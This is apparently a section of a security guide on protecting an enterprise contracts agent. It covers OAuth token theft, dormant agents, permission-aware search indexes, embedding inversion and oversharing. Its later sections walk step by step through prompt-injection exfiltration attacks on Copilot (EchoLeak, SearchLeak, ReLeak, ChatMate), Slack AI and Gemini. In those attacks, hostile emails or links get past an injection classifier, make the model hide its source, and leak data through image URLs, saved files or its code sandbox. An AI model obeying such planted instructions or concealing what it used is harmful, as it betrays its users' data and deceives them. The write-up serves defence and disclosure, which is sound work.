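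Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of records, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but by 28 August Google's investigators had found that the attacker also accessed email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

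Cloudflare (2025), an internet-services company that used Drift on its website, was a victim and published a detailed timeline. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and returned several times to count records and study how the support team worked. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after the revocation, and reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had probably pasted them while asking for help. It saw no sign that anyone had misused the tokens, and replaced them all.

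Short token expiry protects better against attackers who need time to prepare than against those who already know what they want. The export took only three minutes, so an access token that lasted an hour would have been enough to complete it. But without a way to renew that token, the attacker could not have spent four and a half days preparing.

Customers' choices about what to connect also limited the damage. The software company Elastic found that a single email account was exposed through Drift and that its Salesforce system was unaffected. Larsen and colleagues add that the attacker could reach only the mailboxes that each organisation had specifically connected.

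Cloudflare recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses. Genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, so this check could have blocked requests that the attacker made from elsewhere with stolen tokens. It would not have stopped an attacker who sent the requests from inside Drift's own systems.

A firm that buys a hosted agent faces the same exposure, since the vendor may keep tokens for all its customers in one place. The secret that identifies the agent's software also needs protection. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework of AI agents for offensive security, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organisations. Coding agents that accidentally publish credentials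 make these searches easier.

### Agents that nobody uses

Agents can keep their access long after people stop needing them. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October study by the vendor Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had no recorded run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had none in the previous 180.

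The 76% includes some agents that are waiting for their next scheduled run, because a quarterly job can go 60 days without running. The 180-day figure excludes those, so 44% is a better estimate of the share of agents that people have abandoned. Arrakis's customers may differ from other organisations, and a security vendor benefits from alarming results. Even if the true share were half of that 44%, more than a fifth of enabled agents would be idle with working credentials.

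A dormant agent is more dangerous if an outsider can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents accepted an unsigned webhook, a web request that starts the agent without proof of who sent it. Anyone who knew the address could start some of these agents. Of all the agents, 19% had non-expiring API keys or tokens in their configuration.

Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says nobody removes an unused agent's access because "in most companies nobody owns it". An unused agent can also be hard to find. Among organisations with agents in the Nudge Security data, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on at least two platforms. Each platform can have its own administration page and permission system.

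### Expiry, rotation and departures

An expiry date ends access even if everyone has forgotten about the agent. Access tokens can be short-lived with little disruption because software renews them automatically. The firm might cancel refresh tokens that go unused for 30 days and make users sign in again every 90 days regardless. Overnight jobs would then sometimes fail because a user was on holiday and hadn't signed in again, which is another reason to run them from a service account with limited permissions.

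Rotation means replacing a credential on a schedule so that stolen copies stop working. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began rotating the secrets for services connected to Salesforce every week. If the stolen credential had been rotated weekly on a schedule the attacker didn't know, it would have had about a 65% chance of changing in the four and a half days between the first login and the export. But a thief who still had access to Drift's systems could have fetched the replacement.

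Some authorisation servers issue a new refresh token at every renewal and cancel the old one. If a thief uses a stolen token first, the agent's next renewal fails, and the server can treat the reuse as a sign of theft and end the whole grant. This method doesn't work for a dormant agent, because the agent never attempts another renewal and the thief can keep renewing access without triggering the check.

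When an employee leaves, closing her account should prevent new tokens in her name, but existing access tokens may work until they expire. Jones and colleagues point out that revoking one token does not automatically revoke other tokens that software obtained by exchanging it. API keys, which work like passwords for programs, may also keep working. During the Drift incident, Salesloft could revoke the affected OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each outside product.

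A move within the company is easier to overlook than a departure because the employee's account stays open. Nudge Security warns that an agent's access may not change when its creator changes roles. Delegated access follows the user's current permissions, so it helps only if someone removes the permissions from their old role.

The firm should record an owner for every agent and review the agent whenever its owner leaves or changes roles. If nobody wants to take over the agent, the firm can disable its credentials at once and delete it some months later. The delay gives people time to notice if they still need something the agent produced, such as a quarterly report.

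### Standards for agent identity

Token exchange is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but it leaves developers considerable freedom in how they describe an agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that this freedom has produced inconsistent tokens and forced organisations to rely on vendors' own conventions. McGuinness proposes separate fields for the registered application, the person who authorised the access and the agent using it. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard, and its April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

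The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at an early stage. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came out in February and gives auditors no requirements to check against. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

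Some vendors offer identities for agents. Microsoft recommends that agents sharing a memory have verifiable identities through its Entra Agent ID service, with access controls that do not depend on the model's behaviour. Registering the contracts agent there would give it its own identity, but the firm would still have to set the agent's permissions and confirm that each connected system enforces them.

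A short trial can show how a particular product handles the agent's identity and access. The reviewer can have a user ask the agent for a document that the user is allowed to open but the agent is not. If the agent returns it, the document store is checking only the user's permissions. The reviewer can then check whether the store's log recorded the agent's name alongside the user's, and revoke the agent's access to measure how long its searches keep working.

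## Limiting which documents a search can return

If the junior buyer asks the contracts agent about a depot, the search should leave out the board paper on closing that depot, however well it matches the question. But agents often search an index instead of the document store, and the paper's access-control list protects the indexed copy only if a developer has also added the permissions to the index.

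### How permissions reach the index

One method copies a document's permissions along with its text. When software indexes the document, it reads the access-control list and stores the identifiers of the permitted users and groups beside each passage. Every query then includes a filter that admits only passages whose stored identifiers match the user or one of the user's groups. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes this design for SharePoint, where many firms keep their files. The design uses permanent account identifiers, which stay the same when someone's name or email address changes.

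Alternatively, the agent can send its query to the document store, which checks the current permission lists itself. Microsoft offers a "remote" SharePoint source that applies SharePoint's own rules without extra configuration. Querying the store directly avoids out-of-date permissions, but the agent depends on the speed and quality of the store's search.

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for developers, combines the two methods. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the index holds a copy of each document's list, and the service looks up the user's group memberships when a query arrives. If an administrator removes someone from the group that can read board papers, that person's searches should soon reflect the change. If the administrator instead removes the group from one paper's list, the index keeps the old list until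 the next synchronisation.

How a service handles errors matters as much as its normal operation. If Azure AI Search cannot look up the permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. If the application does not send the user's token, the service returns only documents that are open to everyone. Before November 2025, preview versions returned every document in that case, as long as the application's own credentials were valid. Microsoft also warns that the service may not enforce permission entries beyond the first 1,000 on a SharePoint file, or the first 32 on a file in Microsoft's Data Lake storage.

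Microsoft also supports a simpler filter, in which the application passes the user's identity as a string. The search service can't check whether the string is correct, so ordinary software, not the model, should set it from the user's sign-in, as with task limits.

### Permissions that are out of date

If the index copies permissions once a night, an access removal made at a random time takes 12 hours on average to reach it, and up to 24. The contracts agent makes about 2,500 retrievals in 12 hours. If the change affects one user, only about 62 of those are hers, and few are likely to involve the document she can no longer access. Hourly synchronisation would cut the average delay to 30 minutes, in which the agent makes about 100 retrievals.

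The average understates the risk because people often remove access for an urgent reason. An administrator who discovers that all staff can open a redundancy list will correct the document's permissions, but the search index won't reflect the change until the next synchronisation. It's safer to delete the file from the index immediately and let the software add it back later with the right permissions. Anything the agent saved to memory from the file may remain there even after the index is corrected.

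Other controls also have delays. *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports that, in a test, new Microsoft 365 rules for blocking sensitive content took days to take effect, although the administration page showed that synchronisation was complete. Changes to existing rules usually take several hours. A reviewer should therefore test a block with a real search before relying on it.

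### Filtering before or after the search

The software can search only the passages the user is permitted to see, or it can search everything and then discard the results the user may not see. Filtering after the search is easier to build, but it makes the answers worse.

A typical user of the contracts agent can open 6% of the firm's documents. If relevance is unrelated to permission, a search for the top 20 passages leaves her with an average of 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 after filtering, and in 29% of searches (0.94²⁰) she gets nothing. To leave her with 10 passages on average, the search must fetch 10 / 0.06, or about 167 candidates. That will still fall short of 10 nearly half the time; fetching about 260 gives a 95% chance of reaching 10. In practice a contracts manager mostly asks about contracts, many of which she can open, so she will usually get more passages than these figures suggest, though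 she will get fewer when the best matches are in restricted files.

Filtering first gives her 20 permitted passages, if that many exist, but it is harder to do quickly. Large vector indexes don't compare the query with every passage. They link each vector to some of its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query while keeping a shortlist of the best candidates. If 94% of the vectors are forbidden, they fill most of the shortlist. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how much longer the shortlist has to be:

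λ = all documents in the index / documents the user may open

Rounded up to a whole number, λ is 17 for the typical user (1,000,000 / 60,000), so a shortlist of 100 becomes 1,700. Search time grows roughly in proportion to the shortlist. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), a benchmark of filtered search methods, also found that filtering after the search tends to slow down more quickly than other methods as fewer documents qualify.

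Some systems try to avoid the longer shortlist by applying the filter as the search follows the links, but they can then miss permitted documents. On a collection of a million vectors, one such method, ACORN-1, found fewer than 40% of the ten best permitted results, while a version with more links found 94% to 97%. The user would not notice the missing documents, because the agent would still answer, using weaker passages.

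Filtering results after the search is also less secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "insufficient alone" because the search has already retrieved the forbidden passage, and a single faulty filter would let it reach the model. Even a working filter can leak information through the search's behaviour. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) demonstrated this on three widely used products.

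Two of these, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, are keyword search systems that give rare words more weight. The weight of a word is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word. The systems count forbidden documents too. Suppose a junior buyer suspects a secret project called Larch. She files one short document containing "Larch" and another of the same length containing a made-up word, then searches for each. In an index of a million documents, a word that appears only in her own file has a weight of 13.4. If one hidden document also contains "Larch", its weight drops to 12.9, and the lower relevance score confirms her suspicion. Espiritu and Cash extended this older trick to searches for the beginnings of words, so an attacker can work out unknown words letter by letter. Where the index also stored short phrases to support autocomplete,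 they could piece together approximate text.

In the PostgreSQL database, response times revealed whether hidden records existed, because checking and discarding a forbidden record takes slightly longer than finding no record. The researchers recovered 99.99% of a million hidden Social Security numbers in two and a half hours by asking whether any value lay in a given range and repeatedly halving the range. They closed this leak by building the permission into the index, so that a query never touched other people's records. The attacker's guesses were then no better than chance, but the fix works only for fairly simple permission rules.

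These attacks need exact scores or precise timings, and the one on keyword search also requires permission to add documents. A user who can only chat with the contracts agent sees no scores, and the model's variable response time would hide small delays in the database. The risk is greater if the agent's tool returns relevance scores or runs database queries that the user supplies.

A language model is a poor substitute for either kind of filter. *ARBITER* (2025) tested models as permission checkers on synthetic roles and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper describes as too low for deployment. Even a good permission filter does not block hostile documents that the user is allowed to read.

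### Files that were open but hard to find

A search can enforce every access-control list correctly and still return a file that the user should not see, because the list gives access to more people than need it. This problem is called oversharing.

Search by meaning makes such files much easier to find. Suppose a manager lists the roles that the firm plans to cut in a spreadsheet called "Larch v3 final" and saves it in a folder that all staff can open. A keyword search for "redundancies" would miss the file because it doesn't contain that word. But if an employee asks the agent whether any jobs in procurement are at risk, vector search can match her question to rows about "headcount reduction" and "exit dates".

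Copilot users encountered this problem early. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at the assistant's launch "staggering". *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, warns that vector search may reveal information that ordinary application permissions would have hidden. A search can return documents it shouldn't either because the index ignores permissions, which the developer has to fix, or because the permissions are too broad, which the documents' owners have to fix.

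Reliable figures on how common oversharing is are hard to find, and one firm's rate is a poor guide to another's. A firm can estimate its own rate with little work. If a reviewer checks a random 200 of the 60,000 documents that a typical user can open and finds 10 that the user shouldn't see, the rate is about 5%, or 3,000 documents. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. A random sample can easily miss a small number of very damaging files, so it also helps to search for salaries, passwords, dismissals and acquisitions from an ordinary employee's account.

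Correcting thousands of access lists takes months. In the meantime, an administrator can hide whole sites from the agent. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery, for example, hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. It is quick, but Copilot then can't use those sites to answer legitimate questions, and employees can still open the overshared files directly.

### Secrets spread over several documents

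Even perfect access-control lists can't prevent aggregation, in which several documents a user is allowed to read combine to reveal something she isn't allowed to know. The junior buyer can't open the board paper about the depot. But she may have access, for good reasons, to a lease that ends in June, a haulage contract with no deliveries to the depot after May, an order to collect its computers and a notice that the site has stopped hiring, which together reveal that the depot is closing.

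A patient employee could always have worked this out, but she would have needed to suspect something and look in four places. An agent asked "What is happening at the depot?" may retrieve all four passages in one search and write the conclusion. With persistent memory, it could also gather them over several sessions.

Some documents reveal a secret only when read together. An access-control list cannot prevent this, because it specifies only whether each user may open each document. The rule would have to cover combinations, such as "the lease or the haulage contract, but not both". The 60,000 documents open to a typical user form about 1.8 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Somebody would also have to know in advance which combinations reveal a secret, and a list of those combinations would itself be sensitive.

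*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats what a reader can infer from retrieved text as a separate problem from who may access it. Some of the defences it covers use differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that no single item has much influence on the output. This might suit an agent that reports trends across thousands of customer complaints, but it doesn't suit a contracts agent, whose users need the exact renewal date in one agreement.

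The firm can reduce the risk by limiting what each task may search. An agent using an access token for the haulage renewal could not search the lease or the hiring notice. For a few very sensitive projects, the firm can ask the project team which ordinary documents would reveal the secret and restrict those until the announcement. Neither measure helps much with an agent meant to answer any question from any department.

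### Passages, summaries and vectors

Protecting a document does not automatically protect text derived from it. The search index may still contain passages from a file after its owner deletes the file. A summary that the agent saves as a new document usually inherits the permissions of its folder, so a summary of five restricted contracts, if saved in a team folder, is open to the whole team. After the next index update, other people's searches can return it.

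Microsoft has partly addressed this with sensitivity labels, tags such as "Confidential" that other controls can act on. Kusenberg (2026) explains in *Copilot Created the Document* that since July 2026 the files Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources. In a test with invented data, a report that Copilot wrote from a highly confidential conversation automatically received the matching label. But if nobody has labelled the sensitive files, a summary of them will have no label to inherit.

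Vectors can also reveal the text they were made from. Organisations sometimes keep these lists of numbers in the belief that nobody can turn them back into text, but in 2023 Morris and colleagues did so with a method called vec2text. The attacker trains one model to predict a text from its vector. A second model compares the vector of the predicted text with the stolen vector and revises the wording, repeating this until the two vectors are close. With the best settings, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

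Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the method on commercial embedding models. They used 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five revisions. Ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's model. Repeated openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health-related texts easier to recover. Training the two attack models for OpenAI's vectors took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which a determined attacker could afford.

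These rates don't apply directly to a document index. A passage of 512 tokens has about 2,000 characters, nearly 30 times as many as the test texts, so exact recovery is probably much rarer. The tested OpenAI vectors contained 1,536 numbers each, while OpenAI's document search uses 256 by default, which leaves less information to recover. But a thief may not need the exact wording, and the reconstructed sentences were usually close in meaning to the originals. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and amounts survived.

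Newer attacks also need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training and no stolen examples of text paired with vectors. The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model the target uses, which any customer of a commercial service can do.

One defence adds random noise to the vectors, which makes recovery harder but can also make search less accurate. Another multiplies every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this has no practical effect, because an attacker can cancel the multiplication by rescaling each vector to a standard length.

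Many indexes store the text of each passage beside its vector, so a thief can read the text without having to recover it from the vector. Recovery matters when the vectors are stored apart from the text, such as with an outside supplier or in a backup. The firm should give vectors the same protection as the documents they came from and delete both at the same time.

### The Copilot confidential-email fault

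Labels also let an organisation block an agent from using material that the agent's user is allowed to read. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential".

In early 2026 that rule failed for some email. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes service advisory CW1226324, in which Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders appeared unaffected. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February.

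According to The Stack, Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. It was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February, more than four weeks after the first reports. The advisory attracted little attention for two weeks, perhaps because it described the problem only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". Microsoft did not say whether the fault began on 21 January or customers only noticed it then.

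ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The user had written the messages, so by Microsoft's account no colleague could read them through Copilot. But organisations had used the rule to keep confidential text out of the AI system altogether, and it failed to do so. Users could have shared summaries that contained the text. Organisations with no other safeguard had no protection against the agent reading their most sensitive email until the fix arrived.

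The rule also has gaps when it works as designed. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that Copilot can still cite a blocked file or reveal its title, and that users can get round the block by uploading files into a prompt. A title alone, such as "Closure of the Leeds depot", can disclose the secret. Rules based on labels also miss sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to keep such files out of answers from Cowork, one of its agents, if Microsoft's software has already classified them as sensitive. The estimated date for this change is January 2027.

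### One large index or several smaller ones

The firm can keep all its documents in one index and filter each search, or build separate indexes for departments, tasks or users. The table compares three options for the contracts agent. As in the earlier example, a typical user can open 25,000 of the 90,000 contracts and supplier letters, and a document's relevance to a search is assumed to be unrelated to whether the user can open it.

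| Design | Document copies in the index | Candidates for 10 permitted passages | Forbidden documents a user could reach if the filter failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index of the whole store | 1,000,000 | 167 | 940,000 |
| One index of contracts and supplier letters | 90,000 | 36 | 65,000 |
| One index for each of the 40 users | 2,400,000 | 10 | 0 |

Giving each user a separate index removes the need for a filter, but the indexes then store each document about 13 times on average. Han and colleagues simulated one index per role and found that it required between 5.3 and 15.1 times the storage of a single index. Each change to a shared document's permissions also has to reach every copy, and a bug that opens the wrong user's index would expose every document in it.

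Compromises between these designs can keep extra storage low. *HONEYBEE* (2025) groups documents according to which roles can read them, and in one test it created 20 groups using 1.4 times the original storage. Han and colleagues' method found at least 99% of the correct results with about 10% extra storage. Both approaches rely on roles that stay fairly stable. A firm that grants access file by file would have many more combinations to handle. Separate indexes are also not worthwhile when users can read nearly everything, and Han and colleagues switch to a single filtered index once a query covers more than 80% of the documents.

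For the contracts agent, the index of contracts and supplier letters is the best starting point. Leaving out all other documents enforces the agent's own limit, and a permission filter inside the index enforces the user's. However, the agent can't answer questions that depend on documents outside the index, such as board minutes or engineering reports. If the firm later wants an agent that covers all departments, it can use a larger filtered index for ordinary documents and keep personnel files and board papers in separate indexes, which the agent opens only for users entitled to them. Questions that span several indexes take longer, because the software has to search each one and merge results whose scores may not be comparable.

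## How hostile documents steal data or corrupt answers

A supplier's email in the contracts agent's shared inbox passes every permission check, because all 40 users are allowed to read it. Once the agent retrieves the email, instructions in the text may lead the model to disclose other documents, or the model may repeat a false statement from it as fact. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft on commercial products, but most of the evidence on false content comes from laboratory tests.

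### EchoLeak step by step

EchoLeak is the best-documented theft of this kind. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how an outsider with no account at the target company could take data from an employee's Copilot session by sending one email. The attack was zero-click, meaning it needed no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the agent.

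The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and the search returned the attacker's email. The attacker could not know the question in advance, and a short email on one subject would match only questions about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that repeated the same instructions under headings on different personnel topics. If the search software splits such an email into passages, each passage can match different questions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search engine worked and gives no retrieval rate, but Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, count this step as a failure of least privilege because Copilot put an outsider's text in the same input as internal documents.

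Microsoft also had a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection and keep it away from the model. The email got past it because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might help, but ordinary business email is full of requests to find, summarise and send things, and a classifier that blocked all of them would make the agent useless for email.

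The model then followed the instructions to pick the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another case of the confused deputy, because the attacker couldn't read the files but Copilot could. Copilot had no effective safeguard to keep trusted and untrusted text apart once both were in its input. The attack could steal anything in that input, including the chat history and the documents Copilot had fetched to answer the question.

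To get the data out, the attacker needed the address to remain in Copilot's answer. Copilot formats answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images. A filter removed links to outside websites if they were written in the usual way, but missed a variant that gives the address separately from the link's text. With this gap alone, the attacker would have received the data only if the employee clicked the link.

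Browsers load images without a click, so the researchers had the model write an image instead, using the same variant. The page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, should have blocked the image because the attacker's domain was not on it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams domain with a service that would fetch any address in a request. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the attacker could read the private data in that server's log of requested addresses.

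Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee. But the email included an instruction to its reader not to mention the email, and Copilot left it out.

Microsoft could fix the link filter and the Teams service like any other faulty software. The classifier is harder to fix because a hostile email can have the same wording as a legitimate one and differ only in its purpose.

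Microsoft deployed its fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and customers did not need to act. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, while Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. SiliconANGLE's weaker claim is safer, because in a company's network logs the theft would have looked like a browser loading an image from Teams. Ravia writes that, to Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs had protective software to offer, but if the claim is right, a customer's main protection before the fix was to limit what Copilot could read.

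### SearchLeak and the dispute over its severity

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the security vendor Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click. Varonis disclosed it in June 2026, and Microsoft recorded it as CVE-2026-42824. The attack combined three flaws, all of which Varonis considers necessary.

The attack started with a link to Microsoft's website. The address of Copilot's search page can include a query, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so when the victim clicked, it carried out whatever the attacker had written into the link. Filters for fraudulent links were unlikely to block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain.

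Copilot's answer then included an image whose address contained the stolen text. Microsoft's safeguard turned the image's code into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model produced it, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

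The remaining flaw resembled the one in Teams. The content security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetched a picture from any address given in the request, including one on the attacker's server.

In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the title of an email. A title can be enough for an attacker because some services put one-time login codes in the subject line, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that these codes often stay valid for several minutes. SearchLeak also let the attacker choose what Copilot searched for, whereas EchoLeak took data that was already in the input. At the example firm, an attack on a typical user could have reached her mailbox and 60,000 documents, although a web address can hold only a small part of that data.

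Reports differed on how serious the flaw was. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale but gave it 6.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, while The Next Web found a score of 6.5 from both Microsoft and the database. TechRadar reported "10/10 critical", which matches neither score and may be a misreading of Microsoft's label.

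The click probably explains the gap between 6.5 and 7.5. CVSS rates how easy a flaw is to exploit by multiplying several factors, one of which is 0.85 if the attack needs no action from the victim and 0.62 if it does. For a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read data but not change it, the formula gives 7.48 with the higher factor and 6.43 with the lower one, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 and 6.5. One click is a small obstacle in a firm where people open dozens of links a day, so the lower score is not very reassuring. Neither score reflects how many documents the victim can open.

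Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and, according to The Next Web, found no evidence of malicious use.

### ReLeak and the new ways out

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team that found them had also found EchoLeak, and had joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security.

Each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary work question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not have carried out openly hostile instructions, but the email's instructions looked like legitimate requests and got past Microsoft's injection classifier. The attacks differed in their outgoing channels:

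| Flaw | How the data left | Date of fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server | 17 September |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background software followed the link | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-124115 | The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server | 15 November |

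Closing the chat would not have stopped the saved-file attack. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Microsoft's servers made the request, so the browser's list of permitted domains did not block it.

The code attack contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which says that the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, has no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them. A reviewer of such an agent should test whether its code can contact an outside server, rather than rely on the product's description.

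Microsoft raised its CVSS severity score for this flaw from 7.4 to 8.6. For a flaw that exposes data beyond the faulty component, the CVSS formula gives 7.4 if the attack requires the victim to act and 8.6 if it doesn't. Microsoft may therefore have assumed at first that the attack needed a click.

The Bing attack is the clearest example of a problem returning after a fix. SearchLeak had used a similar route, which Microsoft had dealt with by mid-June. Cato submitted its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so Bing was again sending stolen data to outside servers within about ten weeks. Counting from Cato's reports, Microsoft took at least 87 days to fix the Bing fault, at least 83 days to fix the one involving saved files, and between 28 and 50 days to fix the one involving the code sandbox. Customers could not install a fix themselves in that time because the faults were in Microsoft's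 service.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Microsoft's advisory requires no action from customers. Cato sells security products for AI, so it has a reason to stress the danger, as in its verdict that "too little progress has been made". Microsoft fixed all three flaws, so their existence is not in doubt.

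Cato found them using AI agents, directed by human researchers, that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can automate the same work, so a safeguard that depends on nobody finding wording that gets past it will probably fail sooner than it would have in 2025.

The attacks described so far send out only what the attacker decided in advance to ask for. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack without this limit. When a user asked Copilot about a malicious document, a live channel opened between the chat session and the attacker, who could then send prompts, read Copilot's replies and decide what to ask next. The attacker could begin by asking which projects the victim works on, instead of guessing. Lahav works for Rubrik, which also sells security products. The United Nations University (UNU) notes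 that CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, could also leave entries in memory that steered later replies.

EchoLeak relied on Copilot's ability to display images. Saving files and running code are useful features, but each gave attackers another way to get data out. The list of places where an agent can send data therefore needs rechecking whenever the vendor adds a feature. Closing these channels one at a time does not fix the underlying cause, so some designs keep untrusted text apart from private data.

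### The same pattern at Slack and Google

Microsoft is not unusual in this respect. Willison regards EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already familiar from other vendors' products.

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions from an organisation's Slack messages. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace and posted instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined but every member could search. When a victim asked Slack AI for a software key that she kept in a private channel, the search returned both her message and the attacker's. The answer contained a link presented as a way to log in again. The key was hidden in the link's address, so clicking the link sent the key to the attacker.

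No permission check failed, because the victim was allowed to read both messages. Slack at first replied that members were meant to be able to search public channels. Its owner, Salesforce, later said it had patched the problem and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. This attack is less serious than EchoLeak because the attacker needs an existing account, though many workspaces include contractors and guests from other firms.

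In December 2025, the vendor Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's search and assistant product for companies. An outsider without an account could share a document, or send an email or calendar invitation, with instructions hidden in it. When an employee later ran an ordinary search, Gemini retrieved the hostile text and followed it. It searched the company's connected mail, calendars and documents for sensitive terms, then put what it found in the address of an image that the browser loaded. Google responded by changing how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, which is a deeper change than blocking one kind of link.

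These products use different models and search software, so the cause is probably the design they share, which puts outsiders' text and private data in one input and leaves some way for data to get out. How often an attack would succeed is much less certain, because researchers publish the attempts that worked, often after many adjustments, and rarely the ones that failed. Neither Microsoft nor the researchers reported a real theft through any of the Copilot flaws. A reviewer of the contracts agent can treat it as established that one supplier's email could expose another supplier's prices, but has no sound basis for estimating the yearly probability.

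### False documents that contain no instructions

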